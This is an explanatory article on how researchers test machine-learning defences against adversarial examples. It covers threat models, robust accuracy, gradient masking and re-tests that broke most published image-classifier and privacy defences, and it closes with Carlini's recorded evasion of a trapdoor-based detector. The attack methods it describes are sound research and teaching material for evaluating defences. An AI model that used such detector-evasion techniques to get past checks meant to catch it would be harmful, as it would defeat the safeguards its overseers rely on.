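# Testing machine-learning defences against the strongest attack: how researchers are trained to do it and what norms support it

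## What a robustness claim says and why its author often tests it badly

Machine-learning models make mistakes on inputs that have been deliberately altered, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them since about 2013. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of these defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) counted more than 3,000 papers on the subject and added that it was often unclear which defences worked. Much of the difficulty lies in testing, because a defence has to hold against attackers who will study it, and the first person to test it is usually the person who built it.

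### One classifier and its attacker

CIFAR-10 is the standard collection of small colour photographs sorted into ten classes, among them dog, truck and airplane. A neural network that classifies these photographs computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and each value lies between 0 and 255. If an attacker shifts each value in a photograph of a dog by at most 8 steps up or down, a person still sees a dog, but an undefended network may well classify it as a truck. Croce and colleagues use this limit for CIFAR-10 and write it as ε = 8/255.

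A defence is a change to the network, or a component added to it, meant to keep the answers correct under such an attack. Carlini's 2019 conference talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, defines it as a network that is accurate on the test data and resists adversarial examples. The definition includes accuracy because a network that answers "dog" to everything resists every attack but is right only about a tenth of the time. In adversarial training, one of the best-known defences, the developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered photographs. Other defences compress each photograph or transform it at random before it reaches the network, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Defences like these usually make the network less accurate on unaltered photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a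 comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, the robust CIFAR-10 models average 12 points below the best ordinary model and about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same architecture.

The limits on the attacker make up the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the example, the goal is any wrong answer and the capability is the shift of 8 steps. An attacker could also want one particular wrong answer, and the makers of a malware filter may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send it photographs and read the answers.

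Nobody can test the claim fairly without a threat model, because an attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing the dog with a truck. If the claim covers pixel changes of up to 8 steps, fooling the network with a change of 20 reveals something useful about it but doesn't refute the claim. Real attackers need not respect a limit on pixel changes, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited". They defend it because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

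### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

The usual measure of a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network gives the correct answer for every change that the threat model allows:

$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]
$$

Here *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label, *x′* an altered version, and *D* the distance between the two (in the example, the largest change to any colour value). The term **1**{·} equals 1 when the network *f* is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum picks the worst result within the allowed changes, so a photograph counts only if the network is right on every allowed version. The expectation averages over photographs. Carlini and colleagues give a similar formula that uses the network's loss (a measure of its error) instead of whether it is right, and so takes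 a maximum instead of a minimum.

The worst case is different from the ordinary failure rate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

Nobody can compute the minimum by trying everything. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph can take up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known exact method avoids a running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Researchers instead use search procedures, called attacks. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the network's error would change with each colour value (the gradient), moves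 every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any value that has crossed the limit, and repeats.

Whatever the procedure, it ends with one altered photograph, *A(x)*. That photograph is one of the allowed versions, so the network cannot do worse on it than on the worst version:

$$
\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x))=y\}\;\ge\;\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}
$$

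Averaged over all photographs, the accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the robust accuracy. A successful attack shows that the defence fails on that photograph, but another attack may still succeed where this one failed.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 photographs under one attack and 5 under a second. Its robust accuracy on these photographs is then at most 5%. The 80% reflects only the weakness of the first attack, and averaging the two figures is meaningless because an attacker can use the better method. The bound may be even lower. If the first attack fools the model on 2 of the 5 photographs that the second left correctly classified, only 3 are classified correctly under both attacks, and the bound is 3%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to take the worst result across all attacks for each photograph before averaging over the photographs.

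Gaps of this size occur in practice. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, applied a stronger attack to defences that had done well against the attacks in their original papers. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for a defence that cleans up the image before classification, and from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 for another, PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true risk and its measured risk its "obscurity" to the attack. They also point out that a test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary error, which may be too high or too low and improves with more data, whereas a weak attack always makes the defence look better than it is, however many photographs are tested.

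*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the network's answers. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence and divided all its class scores by a constant. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the network gives the same answer to every photograph and its robust accuracy stays the same. Yet PGD worked far better against the rescaled scores than against the originals, where nearly all the gradients had vanished in the computer's arithmetic. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker although small changes to the input can still cause wrong answers.

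A robustness claim covers every possible attack within the threat model, but the experiment behind it tests only a few. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the author has to show that no attack works. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would have detected adversarial examples if there were any, which is easier to answer.

Another way to support a robustness claim is mathematical certification, which proves, for a given photograph, that no allowed change alters the answer. A program called a verifier tries to show that the correct class outscores all others over the whole allowed set. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) distinguish exact verifiers, whose running time can grow exponentially, from approximate ones, which may, for instance, track the lowest and highest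 value that each part of the network could take, layer by layer. Approximate verifiers can fail to certify a robust photograph but don't certify a vulnerable one, so the share of photographs with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. With the limit at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network that they trained against attacks got 73.55% of unaltered photographs right, and 41.99% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten photographs within its time limit of 1,000 seconds. A second network of the same architecture, trained for certification, reached 35.84% certified and 36.69% under attack. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between two figures less than one point apart, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 53.69%, almost 20 points lower than the first network's. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof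 holds only for the photographs that somebody has checked and gives no guarantee for new ones.

### Why authors stop too early

Most authors therefore rely on attacks, and how much an attack reveals depends on the effort put into it. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool", and they think it applies to security evaluations more than to anything else. An author who has worked hard on a defence would like it to hold, and can easily conclude that it is robust when the well-known attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues write that the author must then change sides and try as hard as possible to show that it is not.

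Authors need skill as well as willingness to attack their own defences. An author knows the defence in detail but may know the attacks mainly as software with default settings. Other people chose and tested those settings on earlier defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly on a new one. The more unusual the defence, the less its author can infer from their failure. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because the author made a correctable error in applying them. Croce and Hein trace several such failures to causes as simple as a fixed step size in PGD.

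A mistake in an attack is hard to notice from the result. In his talk, Carlini summarises the usual machine-learning workflow in a few lines of code: train the model, measure its accuracy on the test set, announce a record if the number is high enough and otherwise keep tuning. To test robustness, he changes a single expression so that the model is measured on the output of an attack instead of on the test set itself. The rest of the workflow stays the same, including the habit of tuning until the score is high. A mistake in ordinary training code usually lowers the score, which prompts the researcher to look for it, but a mistake in the attack raises the score, so a researcher hoping for a high number has no obvious reason to look further.

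Even authors who take care can test their defences badly. Carlini describes a group of defences from a 2018 conference whose authors had made a serious effort at evaluation, typically giving it half of their paper, yet most of the defences failed (the counts come in the next section). Croce and Hein found that even authors who tried to follow the published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, which they blame on the lack of any procedure that works without fresh tuning for each defence. The account of authors' motives is plausible, but it is the judgement of researchers with long experience of breaking defences, not a measurement of how authors behave.

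### What cryptography had already learned

Cryptographers met the same problem much earlier. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, code books and devices that an army has to hand out to many people, any of whom might lose them in the next engagement. He did not mean the secrecy of the key, which correspondents should be able to change at will.

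Under Kerckhoffs's assumption, anyone testing a machine-learning defence must assume that the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this even to black-box threat models, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each photograph qualify if the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defender always adds to the network's output does not qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Under Kerckhoffs's assumption, the only real test is an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the particular defence, rather than a static attack, which reuses a fixed set of inputs regardless of the defence.

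Kerckhoffs was also astonished that professors recommended wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He thought they did so because the study of codebreaking had withered since governments closed the offices where they used to open and decipher private letters, and because nobody was publishing serious work on it any more.

The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the problem its best-known form. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that any designer, from a beginner to a leading expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part, he said, is to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), he quotes Charles Babbage making a similar point in 1864. Babbage was criticising the conviction that one can build an unbreakable cipher, while Schneier was criticising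 people who fail to break their own cipher and treat that failure as evidence that it is unbreakable. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client who insisted on designing his own algorithm and called himself a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's firm broke the algorithm in a day and, after the client repaired it, broke it again in two days.

Expertise does not exempt anyone from the remark. Schneier says of Twofish, a cipher that he helped to design, that its strength lay in the analysis and that anyone could have come up with the design. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking it and simplified versions of it, and he credits their earlier experience of breaking other people's ciphers for whatever confidence they had in the result. (He advised newcomers to start the same way, and wrote a course for them.)

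The parallel with cryptography is limited. Carlini, who credits the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans, observes that cryptographers expect an attack on a good cipher to succeed with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸ and call the cipher broken if someone raises that to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defence is considered good if the attack succeeds half the time and broken if it always succeeds. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on Croce and colleagues' board in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56% against the best attack then known, so the attacker already succeeded on a third of the photographs. A robustness claim in this field is therefore nearly always a percentage, and a better attack can lower it by a few points without anyone declaring the defence broken. Carlini himself compares the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

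## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Between 2017 and 2022, four teams each took a batch of published defences, 41 in total, and attacked every one again. Nearly all the defences were for image classifiers, and 39 turned out weaker than their authors had reported. The two exceptions were both forms of adversarial training. A fifth team found similar failures among privacy defences in 2024. The count gives a rough estimate of how often defences tested only by their authors are weaker than reported, although the teams chose their batches for different reasons and did not all measure failure in the same way.

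### Before authors adapted their attacks

The earliest batch consisted of detectors, which try to recognise and reject altered inputs. Researchers had turned to them by 2017, after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the idea, each against an attacker unaware of the detector and then against one who knew it fully. Even against the unaware attacker, six did much worse than their authors believed. Against the informed one, five made the network no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple data.

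Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average size of the change an attack needed. One detector they tested was a second network that read the classifier's inner layers, and it caught 99% of the photographs altered by simple attacks. When they switched to a stronger attack, the best copy of the detector they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of unaltered photographs. They then built an attack against the detector itself and evaded it completely. The changes had to be about a third larger on average, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

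Another case shows how an honest experiment can mislead. One detector was based on an observed statistical difference between adversarial examples and ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and traced it to the edges of the images, where the pixels are almost always zero and the usual attacks change them. On CIFAR-10 photographs the difference disappeared. It was a quirk of MNIST, and an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the edges alone.

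Carlini and Wagner judged only one detector "not completely broken". It switches off random parts of the network, runs the same image through it many times and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Their attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before. These changes were still invisible.

The 2017 results also have a weakness, because Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors and had to rebuild them. A poor copy would make a detector look worse than it was, so in several cases they first reproduced the detector's good results against simple attacks.

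A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined every defence accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This left nine papers, after excluding two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows necessarily from the way a defence is built. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model. In their conclusion, they count all seven as circumvented. The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with a similar one produced by a generative network. It still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly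 under their attack.

In two of the seven cases, the defence's authors had thought of a stronger attack and dismissed it. One group resized and padded each photograph at random, and wrote that an attack over many random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The PixelDefend team had considered it too hard to compute gradients through their whole system. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients instead and reduced accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues got a similar result with a different attack.

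A defence can also make a network less robust. In thermometer encoding, each colour value becomes a row of ones and zeros, which makes gradients hard to compute. The paper that proposed it combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoded network had learned to resist a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

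### After authors had learned to adapt them

The authors in the ICLR batch had all argued that their defences would resist adaptive attacks, but they had relied on attacks that took little account of those defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. If ignorance had been the main cause of the earlier failures, the newer defences should have held up better.

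Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got past all of them. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a network without the defence. They found no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks in three of the papers, so the lesson about adaptive testing rests on the other ten. In many of those, the researchers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what needed to change for their own. Tramèr and colleagues did better without new techniques, and they concluded that the fault lay in the evaluation method.

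Some of the errors were elementary. One group trained several networks to make different mistakes, so that a single altered photograph would be less likely to fool them all, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs altered within a small limit. The group had tested this defence with a range of attacks, but several ran for only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues took the group's own evaluation code and made the steps three times larger, which cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per photograph. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

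Another group adversarially trained a separate detector for each class and designed an attack for the complete system. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this group "seemed to have done everything right", and they expected the defence to resist their own attacks. But they found one flaw in the group's attack. It tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, although an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class that the network predicts. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for the other. The group had known the norm and followed it carefully but still overestimated the defence's robustness, because designing a strong attack also takes skill.

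Most defences are fixed once training ends, but some newer ones run a further optimisation on each photograph as it arrives, either to clean the photograph or to adjust the network to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Six had appeared at major conferences, one at a workshop and two only as preprints. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all nine, by between about 5 and 13 percentage points for five of them and between 36 and 52 for the other four.

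Earlier errors recurred in this batch. One group argued, as some of the ICLR authors had, that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible, but Croce and colleagues carried one out. Two other groups mistakenly ran AutoAttack on the network underneath their defence and then fed the results to the defended system. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails, and the underlying network already resisted most attacks, so most of the supposedly adversarial test set consisted of unaltered photographs.

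The table compares the original claims for twelve of the defences with the results of re-tests. The 2018 figures come from Athalye and colleagues, the 2020 figures from Tramèr and colleagues, and the 2022 figures from Croce and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of the same or a comparable network without the new component, where these researchers measured it. All rows are for CIFAR-10 except the second, which is for ImageNet.

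| Defence | Re-tested in | Largest change per colour value | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Without the new component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | about 8/255 | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | about 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% | not given |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) with adversarial training | 2020 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | not given |
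| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 2020 | about 8/255 | 57% | under 5% | not given |
| Several networks trained to disagree | 2020 | about 2.5/255 | 48.4% | 0% | not given |
| Mixup inference (blends each photograph with others) | 2020 | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| ME-Net (deletes pixels and reconstructs them) with adversarial training | 2020 | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |
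| SODEF (adds a layer designed for stability) | 2022 | 8/255 | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control (corrects the network's inner signals) | 2022 | 2/255 | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Purification by self-supervision | 2022 | 8/255 | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Purification with a generative model | 2022 | 8/255 | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Reversal of attacks with natural supervision | 2022 | 8/255 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

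For closed-loop control, Croce and colleagues had to retrain the network, and they reproduced only 34.5%, rather than the claimed 50%, before they attacked it properly. The purification method that uses a generative model partly held up. It kept a third of the photographs correctly classified, while the undefended network kept none, but this was less than half the reported figure.

The last column shows that most of the remaining high figures are due to the underlying networks. Mixup inference, SODEF and the reversal method were all added to networks that were already robust, and after re-testing they did about as well as those networks alone. Croce and colleagues concluded that four of the nine defences they tested had weakened the underlying network. For SODEF, the difference is under two points on 1,000 photographs, and each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so there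 is stronger evidence that SODEF did not help than that it did harm. With these defences, classifying a photograph took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying network alone.

### The same failure in privacy

Some attackers want to learn about a model's training data rather than make the model give wrong answers. In a membership inference attack, they try to tell whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five defences against this attack in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). Four came from peer-reviewed work on privacy, and the fifth was a common training technique that illustrated how a standard attack can miss a leak. They left out several well-known defences that other researchers had already broken.

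Aerni and colleagues adapted their attack to each of five defences and concentrated on the most vulnerable records. They found about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had suggested, and the defences ranked differently. None of the five protected privacy in practice as well as a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. DP-SGD can come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but this version did better even though it had been tuned for accuracy to the point where the guarantee was meaningless.

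Results on an undefended CIFAR-10 network show why the researchers looked at single records. If the attacker may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the photographs outside the training set, the attack identifies only 4% of the training photographs overall. For the most vulnerable photograph, it succeeds 99.9% of the time over many training runs. The average hides how exposed a single record can be.

The tenfold difference is not directly comparable with the falls in the table because it combines a stronger attack with a stricter measure, and the stricter measure alone would have raised the figures. For one of the defences, Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership inference test. Some researchers had instead argued for its privacy by showing that its synthetic training images looked unlike the real ones. As in image classification, the earlier tests used attacks that ignored how the defence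 worked. Defences for language models have a similar history, and researchers broke twelve of them in 2025 (the section on language models describes how).

### What held up

Two claims in the ICLR batch survived, one for adversarial training, in the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, and one for a variant called cascade adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues fooled Mądry's network on many photographs, and it classified 47% correctly at a limit of about 8/255. But they found nothing that contradicted the claims made by Mądry's group, and they noted that Mądry's group had already run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye's group recommended.

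The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was a modest claim. The paper had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation limit, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Mądry's version of adversarial training kept over 70% at the same reduced limit. Confirming a reported figure therefore doesn't show that the defence is good enough to use.

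Since then, adversarial training has been the standard that other defences must beat. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with it did worse than adversarial training alone. The combination with k-Winners-Take-All lost almost all its robustness. In 2024 Aerni and colleagues still described adversarial training as defending against all known attacks, meaning that no known attack destroyed its partial protection.

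Robust accuracy has risen, though unevenly. In 2022, Croce and colleagues measured three fixed models from the research literature and found robust accuracies of 45.0%, 59.2% and 63.0% at a limit of 8/255. The best entry on the RobustBench board in 2021 was a few points higher. None of these figures is the current best. A recent network can still have low robust accuracy. The one that Melis and colleagues trained against attacks in 2026 kept less accuracy under AutoAttack than Mądry's had kept against a different attack eight years earlier. In the *VanillaBench* comparison, there was still a loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

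Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a network trained only on limited shifts of each colour value gains little robustness against changes measured in another way.

### How far the record can be generalised

Only the ICLR batch can be used to estimate how often new defences fail, because its selection rule took in every paper that met it. The count of 39 failures among 41 defences therefore doesn't establish that a new defence has about a 95% chance of failing. In the ICLR batch, seven of nine defences failed, or seven of twelve counting the three that Athalye and colleagues set aside. If the nine were a random draw from a large pool, a true failure rate anywhere between about 40% and 97% would fit the result. The results by type are more informative than the rate, because both defences based mainly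 on adversarial training held and all seven that relied on something else failed.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated an idea, rather than a representative sample. Where two defences rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They picked one defence because it relied on what they considered a common misconception, and another because they thought it might survive. They published results for every defence they had initially selected, so they cannot have dropped any that withstood attack. The thirteen failures out of thirteen show that careful authors can get an adaptive evaluation wrong, but not how often this happens.

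The other batches were skewed in different ways. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest papers on detection, written when nobody had much experience of attacking detectors. Croce and colleagues aimed for a varied set of recent methods and gave no stricter rule. Aerni and colleagues left out defences that were already broken, which removed some easy failures from their count. Claims failed even after passing peer review. All the defences in the ICLR and 2020 batches had been accepted at conferences, whereas Carlini and Wagner cite five of the seven papers they tested only as preprints, and those five proposed eight of the ten detectors. The defences in the 2022 batch's two preprints lost about 5 and 52 points, much the same range as those in accepted papers.

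Publication bias also affects these results, and no team can remove it from its own study. Researchers can publish a successful attack, but a failed one gives them very little to publish because the attack may simply have been weak. Defences that resist attack are therefore likely to attract fewer papers, and a team that found every defence it tested held up might never have written about it. The size of this effect is unknown, but it must make defences look weaker in the published record than they would across all attempts.

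There is also a bias in the other direction, because a re-test gives only another upper bound on robustness, and a defence that survived one may fail the next. A norm of adaptive testing may also have much of its effect before publication, when authors attack their own idea, see it fail and abandon it, so that it is never re-evaluated. The failures of 2020 and 2022 therefore don't show that the norm had no effect, since it may already have stopped many bad claims.

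The teams overlapped as well. Carlini worked on the first three studies and Tramèr on those of 2020 and 2024. Mądry, whose form of adversarial training performed best in 2018, co-authored the 2020 study. This overlap could influence which defences a team examines and which it respects. It matters less for the individual results, because a successful attack produces an altered photograph that anyone can feed to the network. In 2020, twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed that their defences had been broken, and Croce's team, which shared no members with the other four, reached similar conclusions.

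Adversarial training's record is more useful for judging a new claim than the raw count of failed defences. Tramèr and colleagues used it to assess a defence built from networks trained to disagree. At one limit on the size of the attacker's changes, its developers reported 30.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that such a defence would do better, so they examined the attack more closely. At half that limit, their own attack reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

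## Training researchers by having them break known defences

The group that tried to fool all of its detectors at once knew it had to design an attack for its own defence, but it still aimed that attack badly. People learn to design attacks well mainly through practice. Researchers in cryptography, and later in machine learning, have written courses in which beginners attack published designs that others have already broken.

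When an attack on a new defence fails, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Practising on a defence that others have already broken removes this ambiguity, because the attack must be at fault if it fails. A student who measures 60% robust accuracy where a published attack left 2% knows that there is a mistake somewhere. Attackers rarely get such quick correction in ordinary research.

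### Schneier's course in breaking ciphers

Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* teaches codebreaking through 42 lessons built from research papers. Readers had asked him for a textbook, but he answered that none existed and that any such book would be out of date before it was printed. A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size chunks, usually by repeating one scrambling step, called a round, many times. In a typical lesson, the student reads the paper that describes a cipher, tries to break the cipher, and then compares the result with the published attack, which Schneier calls the "answer key".

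He ordered the lessons loosely by type of attack and difficulty, and he expected students to skip some and work on several at once. The first practical lesson uses deliberately weakened ciphers. DES, then the American encryption standard, has 16 rounds, and students start with versions that have four or six. He advises students who can't break those to simplify them further until they can.

The next target is the cipher FEAL, which Schneier picked because almost every modern attack works against it. Students first attack it however they like. They return to it after learning differential cryptanalysis, which follows how a chosen difference between two messages changes from round to round, and again after learning linear cryptanalysis, which looks for approximate linear relations among the bits of message, ciphertext and key. In two later lessons, they attack it with refinements of these methods.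 Because the cipher stays the same, students can see what each new technique adds. The course also includes the cipher LOKI-89. Its designers repaired it after attacks, and in a later lesson students try to break the repaired version too.

Schneier tells students to spend at least a week on a cipher without opening the paper that breaks it. They then skim that paper, or read only its abstract, introduction and conclusion, and try for at least three more days before studying the attack in full. Several lessons divide a single paper. For the cipher that protected some mobile-phone messages, for example, the student reads the first two sections and stops before the attack.

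Schneier argues that reading about other people's attacks helps but can't replace experience. An attack paper explains why the attack works but usually leaves out how anyone thought of it and which ideas failed. A student who reads the paper before trying the attack misses the chance to make those mistakes. Schneier also wants students to program their attacks, because doing so often reveals subtleties that theory misses.

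He tells his students that the answer key is incomplete. Better attacks than the published ones probably exist, and some of the published ones contain errors. Nobody had published an attack on a cipher called VINO, so he tells students to try to be the first. The last lesson sends them to the competition for the next American standard, in which five of fifteen candidates were still in the running, and asks them to report any weakness to the organisers. By then they have no answer key and face the original ambiguity again, with much more experience.

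In cryptography, a beginner can make real progress on a strong cipher without defeating it, a teaching advantage that machine-learning researchers mostly lack. Cryptographers count an attack as a break even if nobody could carry it out in practice, and they can often publish a result on a version of the cipher with fewer rounds. Someone learning to attack machine-learning defences can create similar intermediate steps by allowing larger changes to each photograph, or by removing one component of a defence at a time and attacking what remains.

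### Defences rewritten as exercises

In 2020 Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published a *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness* in a public Google Research code repository. It contains 24 implementations of published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which later used the course to test AI systems, explains that Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten the defences to make them as simple and easy to analyse as possible. It compares the result to capture-the-flag exercises, in which security professionals practise by finding a weakness that someone has planted.

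The rewriting saves students a lot of work. For the same benchmark, Carlini and colleagues also collected defences in their original code. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 that definitely proposed a defence, came with code and differed enough from one another. The five researchers were experienced and had help from some of the defences' authors, but after a few hours' work on each paper they had got only 46 running. The rest often failed because the code relied on outdated software or came without instructions. A student who picked one of the 211 papers at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of choosing one that the researchers got working, and could lose a week before attacking anything.

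In the results that Carlini and colleagues list, 22 of the 24 exercises fall into 11 pairs with the same accuracy before any attack, to a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the pairs are probably two versions of one defence, which would leave about 13 distinct defences. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranges from 52.4% to 93.0%, so students also meet defences that greatly reduce ordinary accuracy.

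Published re-tests can serve as the answer key, much as they do in Schneier's course. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues released the code for their attacks on thirteen defences, so a student can compare both the final figure and the method. Simplified code, however, gives students little practice in finding the one line that matters among a thousand, because whatever remains after someone has removed the irrelevant parts is probably important.

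### A break recorded from start to finish

*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows what an experienced attacker does from minute to minute, which papers and exercises do not. The recording lasts about two and a half hours and contains every keystroke of one attack. Carlini started recording before he first opened the defence's code and added a spoken commentary a few days later.

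His target was a defence by Shawn Shan and colleagues that uses honeypots, a computer security term for decoys meant to attract intruders. Its developers plant weaknesses, called trapdoors, in the network during training. They expect an attacker's search to lead to a trapdoor and produce an altered photograph that a detector can recognise. The attacker therefore has to make the network give a wrong answer without triggering the detector.

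The recording tracks the detector's performance by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The detector gives each photograph a score, and a higher score means that the photograph looks more suspicious. If *x′* is an altered photograph and *x* an ordinary one, both chosen at random, and *s* is the score, then

$$
\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr[s(x')>s(x)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x')=s(x)]
$$

Suppose two ordinary photographs score 0.2 and 0.6 and two altered ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The altered photograph has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to decide first how high a score must be for the system to reject a photograph.

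Carlini spent the first 26 minutes introducing the defence and writing tools to make the later work easier. He then wrote an ordinary PGD attack, and at 43:38 he confirmed that its results matched those of the attack in the defence's paper. By then he had used nearly a third of the working time and had not yet weakened the defence. Without this check he could not have trusted any later success, because a mistake in his own set-up might have caused it. Carlini and Wagner had taken the same precaution with several of the detectors they rebuilt in 2017.

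At 59 minutes he began strengthening the attack by adjusting its loss function, the quantity the attack tries to raise or lower. By 72:17 the detector's AUC had fallen to 0.40, worse than random guessing. Before calling this a break, he ran the altered photographs through a clean copy of the defence code, because an attacker who has spent an hour modifying a program may have disabled part of the defence without noticing. Attackers need such checks as much as defenders do, since both are hoping for a particular result.

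Although he could have stopped there, he rewrote the loss function to switch between two modes, depending on whether the photograph already fooled the network or the detector, so that each step worked on the one it didn't yet fool. The AUC reached 0.25 at 116 minutes. He then tried several other changes, some of which didn't help, and in the end he mostly let the attack run longer. This brought the AUC to 0.017 at 141 minutes 55 seconds, meaning that in more than 98% of pairs the detector now scored the ordinary photograph as more suspicious than the altered one.

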